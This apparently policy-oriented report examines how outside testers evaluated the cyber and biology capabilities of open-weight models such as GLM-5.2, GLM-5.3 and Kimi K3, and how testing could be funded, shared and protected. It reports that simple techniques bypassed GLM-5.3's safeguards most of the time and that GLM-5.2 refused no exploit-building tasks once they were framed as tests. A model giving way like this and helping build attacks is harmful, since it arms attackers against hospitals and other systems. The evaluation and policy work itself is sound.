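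That headline has not held up well. Semgrep's text gives Claude Code's score as 32%, while its table gives 37% and 28% for different versions. The comparison also came from one run on one dataset. In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reported a score of 26.8% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, down from 39%. That score was well below Claude Opus 4.7's and only slightly above Opus 4.8's. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was clearly behind Opus 4.8, with 21.4% against 38.1% on ExploitBench and 39.3% against 48.4% on hacking puzzles.

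Semgrep's quick test picked out the right open-weight model for others to study, though it was a poor guide to how that model compared with Claude. GLM-5.2 scored 16 points more than the next open-weight model, and CAISI later judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release.

Graphistry also had results within nine days. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, the company called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. Both companies work in security, and Semgrep's own product took the top two places in its ranking. eWeek concluded on 29 June that the two tests supported the narrow claim that GLM-5.2 can help with security analysis, but did not show that it matched Anthropic's Mythos models at building attacks.

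Attackers were about as quick as the testers. In the week after the release, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. He added that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had seen in real use wasn't very good.

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days after the weights came out and published it nine days later. The extra time allowed more careful work. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. It also tested the leading closed models with their filters off, which Semgrep couldn't do.

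CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the request was framed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building attacks. CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

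### Kimi K3: a result before the weights

Of the three government results, only the joint US and British assessment of Kimi K3 appeared before the weights were due. It came out a week after the model's launch, which left Moonshot four days to reconsider releasing the weights.

CAISI reported that Kimi K3 did not build a full working exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. Its average of 17 out of 32 steps overstates how much of the attack it could do because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

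The assessment opened with how far Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models, but the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for deciding whether to release the weights, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did better on both tests, scoring 32% against 24% on ExploitBench and getting six steps further into the network on average. But neither model built a full exploit, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most worrying result was probably Kimi K3's one completed network attack, which only four publicly released closed models had achieved before.

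Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence. Some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but this requirement doesn't apply to internal use.

### GLM-5.3: the developer gave the warning

The first warning about GLM-5.3 came from its developer, Z.ai. On 14 August the company said that the model's cyber ability had grown faster than expected and that its results on tests of building attacks were more than double GLM-5.2's. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model and the company could strengthen the safeguards.

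In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was, to the best of their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

Semgrep tested GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement, and its result pointed the wrong way. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, three points below GLM-5.2. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds):

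F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GLM-5.3 had a precision of 81.6% and a recall of 13.9%, so it was usually right when it reported a flaw but missed most of the flaws. Semgrep warned that the drop might be due to chance and planned to repeat the test. Even without that uncertainty, the test would have missed the main development, because it measures only whether models can find one kind of flaw, not whether they can exploit it. A reader who relied on this test alone would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was no more dangerous than its predecessor.

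Stronger outside evidence came after the weights were released. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

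Anthropic sells access to closed models, competes with Z.ai, and had restricted access to Mythos Preview on safety grounds, so a finding that open models have weak safeguards supports both its business and its policy. The result on building attacks is more awkward for its business, because a free model came close to one that Anthropic had treated as exceptional. That result could still help Anthropic argue for limits on open models. CAISI's separate finding makes the claim about ability easier to trust, but someone without a product to sell still needs to repeat the comparison of safeguards.

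The safeguards comparison is also less informative about downloaded copies than about hosted ones. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the weights. Weak refusals still matter because they let people with little skill misuse the model without altering it.

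Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai had said much the same 11 weeks earlier. Independent confirmation is valuable when a developer may be exaggerating to attract attention, but this confirmation came too late to be an early warning.

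### Why estimates of the gap differ

Several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They usually match an open-weight model with a closed one that performs about as well on the same tests, then count the months between the two releases.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, shorter tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
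| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, shorter tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| CAISI, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |

Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026, which used GLM-5.3, was six to seven months.

The first two rows describe the same model, so the difference comes from the tests. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the network until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The institute gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Only eight of its 70 short tasks were at expert level, so they provide less evidence about the hardest work.

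A small token budget doesn't seem to explain the four-month figure. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models remained the closest matches. But the institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it thinks it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

The gap also depends on which result counts as a match. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. If Anthropic's 50 and 56 successes count as roughly equal, the gap is between four and five months. An index that combines several tests can give a longer gap, because GLM-5.3 may be close to Mythos Preview at building attacks but further behind at other cyber work. Some people will also measure the gap from when a closed model is announced, and others from when the public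 can use it.

UK AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Its newer estimate is four to seven months, which suggests that open models have been catching up. Epoch AI's later estimate is longer, but it used a different method and model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much weaker the open model is. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, but Mythos Preview had made a large jump two months before GLM-5.2's release. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI's scale for combined ability is a better measure of the difference. A difference of 400 points means the stronger model has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the stronger model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points below it has odds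 of 1 to 10 and solves the task about 9% of the time.

#### Using the gap as a forecast

A reliable estimate of the gap between open and frontier models could warn people months before an open model arrives. By early June, before GLM-5.2 came out, UK AISI was saying that open models could soon match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. The institute later put the gap at four to seven months. Counted from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, that means an open model would catch up between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out at the start of that period.

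This is only one success, and it depends on Anthropic's test. GLM-5.3 completed just three of 13 attacks on Irregular's simulated networks. UK AISI had also cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jumps of April 2026.

Even so, a rough forecast made in summer would have been more useful to a hospital or a water company than an accurate result published three weeks after the weights were released. Such a forecast requires regular tests of open and closed models, with the same tasks and settings. A few institutes can run these tests for the leading models. Hundreds of separate results with different settings would be much harder to turn into a forecast.

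### What small testers added

Small testers have been most useful for their speed. Noah Lebovic, who runs the site Dual Use, published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 28 April, almost three months before UK AISI's public estimate. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) used ten scenarios in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw without help, and gave each model budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens.

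On its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than the open-weight GLM 5.1. But Lebovic found that DeepSeek approached the scenarios differently, so an attacker with both models could do more than an attacker with only one. This matters because the official comparisons ranked models one at a time, while an attacker can download several.

Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) found much less benefit from combining models. Five open and closed models together found eight of 27 known flaws in one program, while the best single model found seven. However, Semgrep tested only whether models could spot one kind of flaw, while Lebovic's scenarios also required an attack. Combining models may help more when there are many possible ways to proceed.

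Lebovic has also used test results to challenge an official claim. On 23 April the White House said in a memo that models made by secretly copying American ones don't match the full performance of the originals. The next day, Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cyber abilities as an example. An institute within the same government would probably have found it harder to reply so quickly.

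Small testers also cover more models. Semgrep's June comparison included MiniMax M3 and Nemotron Super 3, neither of which is in CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2. The wider coverage is useful because people use many different open models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

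Open models are also easier for some academics to study. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

#### Semgrep checks its own result

After its first GLM-5.2 result attracted attention, Semgrep examined whether the models had really understood the flaws they reported. It chose the program on which they had done worst and scanned it five times with each model. It then made several changes:

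- It repaired the flaws a model had found, to see whether the model stopped reporting them.
- It renamed variables and functions, to see whether the model still found the flaws without familiar names.
- It checked whether the model wrongly reported safe code that looked similar.

The models passed most of these checks, so Semgrep concluded that they weren't just matching familiar patterns. It also found that all five models missed the same 19 flaws. They could spot a missing permission check on file downloads, a textbook example, but overlooked the same mistake when it affected documents or other tools.

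A single scan by either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8 found about 14% of the flaws on average. Over five scans, GLM-5.2 found 22% and Opus 4.8 found 15%, because GLM-5.2 reported different flaws each time. A score from one scan would not have shown this difference. The inconsistency is a drawback for a company that wants a dependable scanner, but an attacker needs only one good flaw and can scan again.

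#### What took money or expertise

CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, so free tools help governments too. But the most informative official results also required resources that a free harness doesn't provide. UK AISI had to build its networks before it could run a $46 attempt. CAISI needed powerful processors to run GLM-5.2, and it needed closed-model developers to cooperate so that it could compare GLM-5.2 with an unfiltered Mythos Preview. Outsiders who can't test the best closed models at full strength can't measure how far open models trail them, though they can still rank open models against each other.

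Some of the testers called "small" also had considerable advantages. Semgrep and Graphistry employ security specialists, and Semgrep already had a dataset of known flaws. Lebovic used a purpose-made set of scenarios. Their work is good evidence for helping skilled outsiders, but weaker evidence of what a newcomer would add by running a ready-made test with one command. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 is the closest example of such a test, and its most useful findings came from checking the logs. SaferAI's work on GLM-5.2 needed a large token budget and people who knew why to vary it.

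### Did anyone act on the results?

Little public evidence suggests that an outside test changed any of the three releases. Every published test of GLM-5.2 came after the weights were out. The Kimi K3 assessment came before the weights were released, but Moonshot still released them. The company may have found the result reassuring, because the two governments had stressed how far the model trailed its closed rivals. Neither government had said in advance what score would be a reason to withhold the weights.

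Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, though it announced the decision itself and the delay lasted only two weeks. Outside testing may have had some influence. In June the company published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, and in July CAISI pointed out the omission. In August Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests that outsiders had built. The timing is consistent with public tests and criticism having encouraged Z.ai to report more, but the company may simply have had better results to show. At the least, the public tests let it describe the danger in a way others could check.

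The effect on rules has been just as limited. The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release reportedly excludes open-weight models. In August, Axios wrote that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open models with strong cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He gave the warning three days after Z.ai's announcement and a month before CAISI's assessment.

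Defenders had more reason to act, because they can still patch software and improve security after a model is released. But much of the pressure on them came from closed models. UK AISI says the jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April prompted international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already told organisations to strengthen their basic security. Through Project Glasswing, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar open models were available. Defenders learned from the tests of open models how much of that head start was left.

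Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving cybersecurity. If that is right, a test could be useful without stopping a release, but only if its results led the people who maintain vulnerable systems to act sooner. Nobody seems to have measured whether the summer's results did so.

It is also unclear whether the warnings were justified. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The weights had been out for more than a month by then. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

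The absence of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool. Investigators may also struggle to tell which model an attacker used, because a downloaded copy leaves no records with Z.ai. Tests can show that GLM-5.3 can build an attack, but evidence of actual use depends on victims and investigators sharing what they find.

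## Choosing what to make easy and for whom

Outsiders tested the summer's open-weight models quickly, but their results varied in quality and few people visibly acted on them. Governments, funders, tool makers and hosting platforms can choose or combine six main policies.

| Policy | Who could run it | Main cost | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Any tool maker or academic group | Upkeep | Faults that only the test's owner could find | Attackers practising on the tasks |
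| Publish the harness but restrict sensitive tasks | Tool makers and test owners | Keeping two versions of a test | Free practice material in biology | Attackers writing their own tasks |
| Run a hosted service that returns only scores | An institute, a non-profit or a hosting platform | Computing, security and staff | Leaked tasks and badly contained tests | Attackers trying the model directly |
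| Vet testers and lend them restricted tests | Test owners and universities | Staff time for checks | Casual misuse of the tasks | A borrower leaking them |
| Fund replication | Governments, charities or a shared industry fund | Paying for a test at least twice | Decisions based on one faulty result | Faults that both tests share |
| Leave testing to official institutes | Governments | Scarce specialists | Some amateur accidents and careless publication | Amateurs using the tools they already have |

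Once a model's weights are public, people can still try it on harmful tasks under any of these policies. The policies only affect who can measure the model well and who can use the test material.

### How the six policies would work

#### Publishing tests

A published test is as hard to recall as a published model. Inspect and its hacking tests are already on many people's computers, so a government that changed its mind could only stop paying for new tests. This matters little in cybersecurity, because so many tasks are already public.

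In biology, withholding the sensitive tasks protects people only while attackers can't write good replacements. SecureBio needed 15 experts with doctorates to write BioTIER's prompts, so a novice would probably struggle to do the same, though a trained biologist might not.

#### Returning only scores

A hosted service would let anyone nominate a downloadable model. Staff would run private tasks on it in their own sandbox, check any surprising successes, and send back a score with the number of attempts. The person who nominated the model would never see the tasks or need a sandbox of their own.

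The computing bill could be modest. Running ExploitBench on a model like GLM 5.1 costs about $800, so testing 200 such models would cost about $160,000. Smaller models would cost less. Staff and security would probably cost more than computing.

Attackers could use the service too. Someone training a model to hack could submit one version after another and keep whichever scored best. The service could make this harder by limiting submissions, delaying results and reporting broad ranges instead of exact scores. The service would also need outside reviewers with access to the transcripts, since nobody else could notice a faulty scorer.

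A hosting platform would be well placed to run such a service because it already stores the models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls these platforms the place "where oversight actually happens", since people search there for model documentation and test results. A platform could show a model's score on its download page. But a score for the original doesn't describe a modified version, and the framework notes that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when users upload modified versions. The service would have to test the popular ones separately.

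#### Lending tests

A test's owner could decide who gets which prompts by using tiers like those in BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues divide its 542 prompts into 249 on the most dangerous topics, 149 on research that could also serve misuse, and 144 on harmless or low-risk biology. They want AI models to refuse general users' questions on the most dangerous topics, answer verified researchers' questions on the middle group, and answer everyone's questions on the rest.

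Universities could do much of the vetting. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies let trusted universities and non-profits approve researchers, with each institution answering for any misuse by the people it approves. The University of Michigan already vets researchers who want data on Meta's social media users. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics, and the owner of a test could do the same.

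#### Paying for a second opinion

Most testers would rather examine a new model than repeat someone else's work, so replication needs its own money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls charitable funding unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start.

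This arrangement creates a conflict of interest when the models tested are open-weight, because the Forum's members include companies that sell closed models and could benefit from alarming results about free competitors. A board without company members could reduce the problem by choosing which results to repeat and by agreeing in advance to publish whatever the testers find.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out whether a result is relevant to a decision. This advice is also useful for a funder with little money. A second test of GLM-5.3's hacking ability could affect how quickly organisations patch their systems, whereas another WMDP score for a model that resembles ten others probably wouldn't change anything.

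#### Relying on institutes

Official institutes have the best access and the most experience, but too few people. When the EU published its code of practice in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter said in a statement that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff. In the same statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they complained that nobody at the office had the job of watching for new developments in AI.

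Even a unit of 100 people couldn't examine thousands of altered models. If testing were left to institutes, readers would have no independent way to notice an institute's mistakes. Amateurs would keep testing anyway, with free tools that nobody was paid to keep safe.

### What to do about false alarms

Making tests easier to run will produce more wrong results as well as more right ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose outsiders test 200 different models once each, and four of them (2%) are dangerous. The tests catch 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

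On average, the tests flag 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 dangerous models and 0.05 × 196 = 9.8 safe ones. About 80% of the flagged models are safe, even though the tests correctly clear 95% of safe models, because there are 49 safe models for every dangerous one. A clean result is also weak reassurance, because it only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.9%.

A funder could require a positive result from a second, independent test before anyone raises an alarm. The two tests would both flag a dangerous model 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and a safe one 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Only about 25% of alarms would then be false, but the share of dangerous models missed would rise from 40% to 64%.

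| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models flagged, out of 4 | Safe models flagged, out of 196 | Share of alarms that are false | Share of dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.4 | 9.8 | 80% | 40% |
| Two independent tests agree | 1.4 | 0.5 | 25% | 64% |
| Two tests agree, but half of each test's false alarms come from a shared fault | 1.4 | 5.0 | 78% | 64% |
| Either of two independent tests flags the model | 3.4 | 19.1 | 85% | 16% |
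| One easy test, then a careful retest of flagged models | 2.2 | 0.1 | 4% | 46% |

#### When both tests use the same harness

The 25% figure depends on the tests making separate mistakes. Half of each test's false alarms might instead come from a fault in a shared harness, such as a scorer that gives models credit for finding a leftover answer file. The second test would then repeat those false alarms, and about 78% of the alarms confirmed by both tests would still be false. If the tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons, 64% of those models would still get through. Requiring the second test would therefore let more dangerous models through while barely reducing the share of alarms that are false.

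A second test that repeats every mistake of the first will give the same results, but people will trust them more. For example, if both tests use a scorer that rejects correct answers, a capable model will look harmless both times.

Funders should therefore pay for a different kind of second test, with another scorer and preferably other tasks.

#### Checking the flagged models carefully

The last row of the table assumes that a skilled team retests every flagged model, confirms 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms only 1% of the safe ones. The team would examine about 12 models instead of 200, and nearly all the models it confirmed would be dangerous. The strongest practical argument for easy tests is that they let a few experts concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous. The two tests together would still miss 46% of the dangerous models, mostly because the easy test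 would not flag them, so better elicitation in the easy test would help more than adding a third test.

Testing models that are more likely to be dangerous also reduces the share of alarms that are false. If 20% of the 200 models were dangerous, as might happen if testers kept to major new releases, testing each model once would catch 24 of the 40 dangerous ones and wrongly flag eight safe ones. Only 25% of the alarms would be false, the same as with two independent tests in the original example, and the tests would still miss only 40% of the dangerous models.

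Nobody knows the real error rates, and danger comes in degrees. But the example shows why a hosting platform should run a better test before removing or otherwise penalizing a model over one alarming score. With the first set of numbers, a platform that removed every flagged model would wrongly remove about four for every dangerous one it removed.

### Protecting people who test

Testers may avoid the most useful questions if they could lose their accounts for asking them. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to two safe harbours. The legal one is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The technical one is a promise to try not to penalise those researchers' accounts, to allow appeals, and to restore accounts that the company wrongly suspended.

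In return, researchers would follow coordinated disclosure, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and delete any private data they came across.

The 23 researchers behind the proposal knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They observed that many researchers chose Meta's Llama models because they could run them locally without risking an account. Fear of suspension had therefore already pushed some safety research towards open-weight models.

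One objection is that attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that people would be protected only if they could justify their conduct afterwards. This works better for the legal promise than for the technical one, because a court can later refuse to protect an attacker, but a company can't take back dangerous help its model has already given. Having a university check researchers beforehand partly solves that problem.

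#### What companies have adopted

OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that companies' policies often discouraged outside evaluation.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard agreement for its customers. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim. The agreement covers only AI systems that the customer owns or controls. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the agreement.

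These promises can't prevent criminal charges. The US Justice Department has a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* dates that policy to four years before the article. Longpre and colleagues point out that some AI tests raise other legal problems. For example, making a model produce certain images can be a crime in some places, even for a safety test.

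#### Agarwal's revoked key

The audit of Kimi K3 shows where these protections fall short for people who test open-weight models. On 6 August 2026, Agarwal sent WMDP's biology questions to OpenAI's models and used an OpenAI model as a judge. More grading followed on 8 August. A little over an hour after the access key last worked, Agarwal found that OpenAI had revoked it for "prohibitive biological use".

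The revocation didn't damage the data already collected. Agarwal searched every log made with the key and found no answers that OpenAI had refused or cut short because of the flag. But losing a key partway through an audit can prevent a tester from finishing it in the same way, and other testers may decide to leave biology out.

A legal safe harbour wouldn't have helped Agarwal, since nobody threatened to sue, but a technical one might have, by providing a way to appeal. It's unclear whether the work would have qualified. The proposed promise and HackerOne's agreement both cover research into the company's own systems. Agarwal was auditing Moonshot's model, and was studying one of OpenAI's models as a comparison but using another only to grade answers.

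OpenAI's decision is understandable, because a tester's questions about pathogens can look just like an attacker's. The company could let testers register projects in advance, with a university or non-profit vouching for them, and could contact testers before cutting off a registered key. Testers can also protect themselves by choosing tests with an answer key or by running a judge model on their own computer.

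### Standards for outside evaluators

A company that protects or funds outside testers needs a way to recognise good work. Most standards proposed so far concern what a developer should give evaluators it has chosen.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. The paper is mainly about closed models, but its scheme also shows what a person who downloads an open-weight model has and lacks.

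| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ask questions, read its reasoning and turn filters off | Also fine-tune it and see how likely it thought each word was | Also examine and change its internal activity | Everything in AL3 that concerns the model itself |
| Information from the developer | System prompt, risky topics in the training data and a list of safeguards | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | Whatever the developer has published |
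| Time | At least 20 business days before release | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days | Usually none before release, but no limit afterwards |

Someone with downloaded weights therefore has the deepest access to the model but may know less about it than an evaluator with the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues say that one kind of access generally can't replace another. For example, an outsider can examine every weight in GLM-5.3 and still not know whether Z.ai trained it on tasks that resemble the test. A developer of an open-weight model could provide much of the missing information with little effort by publishing its own test methods and a summary of the risky material in its training data.

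Access to closed models is often much shallower. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They know of no outside evaluator given AL3 access to a closed model. According to Constantin, OpenAI now says it wants assessors of its safeguards to have "grey box" access, which corresponds to AL2 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

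The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues say it sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. It recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own results and known weaknesses. The Forum also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users can. Users can fine-tune any open-weight model, but few developers of these models report having tested fine-tuned versions themselves.

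Other guidance concerns the evaluators' own work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It covers automated tests, which have become easy to run. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance should help third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. In separate advice, the AAIMES Network says evaluators should share as much as they can by default, including enough for others to repeat the work where feasible.

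OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, so a standard for outside testers also has to cover tools and budgets.

A lone tester can follow the advice on reporting with almost no effort, especially if the harness fills in the settings automatically. The conditions on access are harder to meet, because a hobbyist can't make a developer reveal its training data. If platforms or governments accepted results only from people who met every standard, they would exclude careful individuals for something the developer didn't provide. It would be fairer to ask all testers for a complete report, and to require secure facilities only from those who borrow sensitive tasks or train a model to be more dangerous.

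### What current rules require

#### The EU code of practice

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its code of practice is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a tool to help companies meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must meet those duties another way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

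The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The final text of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), excuses many open-source models from the documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version also made independent outside evaluation mandatory for signatories, despite earlier talk of dropping it.

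The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two cases in which a company can skip the outside evaluation: if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The judgement of similarity rests partly on benchmark scores. Easy testing is useful for checking those scores, which anyone can do when the weights are public.

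Tests of open-weight models can also affect what companies must do with closed ones. Under the code, a company doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one. A reliable estimate of the best open-weight model's capability therefore helps determine which closed models still need protection.

The code's approach resembles the two-stage testing in the invented example. Signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points during a model's life and use the results to decide whether they need a full assessment. Whatever the results, they carry out a full assessment before release.

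Most hobbyists have no duties under these rules. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that someone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks can become its legal "provider", which could give them duties. A tester who heavily trained a model in a dangerous field and then uploaded it might fall into this category, which is another reason to keep such models private.

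#### The US voluntary framework

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The White House's framework for testing advanced models before release reportedly excludes open-weight models. Institutes usually test closed models before release by agreement with the developer, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements as voluntary. Without an agreement, CAISI can still test an open-weight model, but normally only after the weights are released.

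In September 2026, OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules could cover open-weight models, but they would need a trusted way to measure capability before release, which outsiders can't provide unless developers give them early access.

#### The framework for open-weight models

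The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives developers more specific guidance, though no company has to follow it. It recommends that auditors have full access to a model's weights and internal activity, and that developers retest the affected parts after any major change, such as one to the training data or tools.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the weights, because even altered versions would pose an acceptable risk.
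- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict the release or carry it out in stages, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should have the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only simplified tests and self-regulation. This saves effort on harmless models, but when the whole field is advancing quickly, a model could stay well behind the leaders and still be better at hacking than anything that worried governments a year earlier. The framework's separate danger limits could catch such a model, but only if someone tests it thoroughly enough to find that it exceeds them.

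These rules don't stop outsiders from running harmless tests on downloaded weights, but they also don't give them reliable access before release. Governments could change this by asking developers of the most capable open-weight models to give a few independent testers several weeks with the model, as Thinking Machines Lab did voluntarily with Inkling. After release, what to make easy depends on the field, the tester and what the tester wants to publish.

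| Field | Tester | What to make easy | What to publish | What to keep private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Newcomer | Tests on known, patched flaws, offline by default | Scores, settings and number of attempts | Working attacks on recent software |
| Cybersecurity | Skilled independent tester | Larger budgets, better general tools and open simulated networks | Scores beside the best existing open-weight model, and some old transcripts | New flaws until maintainers fix them, and tools that sharply improve attacks |
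| Cybersecurity | Official institute or specialist laboratory | Access before release and careful retests of flagged models | Confirmed results and regular estimates of the gap with closed models | Specially trained models and full attack transcripts |
| Biology | Newcomer | Public quizzes, harmless laboratory tasks and a hosted scoring service | Scores, with refusals counted separately | Any hazardous answers |
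| Biology | Vetted researcher | Loans of restricted tests to run offline | Overall scores and refusal rates | Tasks, transcripts and working scorers |
| Biology | Official institute or specialist laboratory | Funding for human studies and secure facilities | Results for people with and without the model | Practical details and specially trained models |
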